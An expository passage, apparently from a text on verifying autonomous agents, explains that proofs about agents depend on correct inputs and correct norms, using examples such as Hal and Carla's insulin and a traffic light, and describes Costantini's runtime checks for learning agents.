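A proof about a model does not show that the information given to the model is correct or complete. If ETHAN's planner omits the fact that a plan would injure a bystander, ETHAN may choose that plan, and the theorem about ETHAN still holds. Agent Java PathFinder can prove that an agent will eventually *believe* it has reached its destination, but a robot with a faulty position sensor can satisfy that property anywhere. Hal might provably never take Carla's insulin when he believes she has no spare, yet still kill her by taking it because he mistook a box of something else for her spare dose.

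A modeller can include such errors in the model. Suppose Hal relies on a camera that wrongly reports a spare in 2 per cent of the homes without one. If he takes the insulin only when the camera reports a spare, the chance that he kills Carla is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent, and a checker that handles probabilities can prove this. But the proof assumes the 2 per cent figure, so someone has to measure it in homes like Carla's.

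The norms may be wrong as well. The property proved for the traffic light requires it to turn green the moment the other light turns red. A controller that kept both lights red for two seconds to let the last cars clear the junction would fail the proof, while a more dangerous one would pass. The meeting example has a similar flaw. If C has crashed B's car, the conditions require C to tell A about the accident and to tell B something else, which fails if A and B talk. Bonnet and colleagues' model treats the two answers as unrelated, so a proof can't reveal the problem.

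A proof about an agent that learns may no longer apply once learning changes the agent's program. Costantini therefore recommends checking the agent while it runs as well as before its release. In her system, a designer specifies a property that should hold over some period, the events that trigger the check, and what the agent should do if the property fails, which can include replacing one of its own components. These checks cover only the properties the designer chose, and they depend on what the agent perceives. If a check uses the same camera as Hal, it will also count the wrong box as a spare dose, so it needs a separate source of information.
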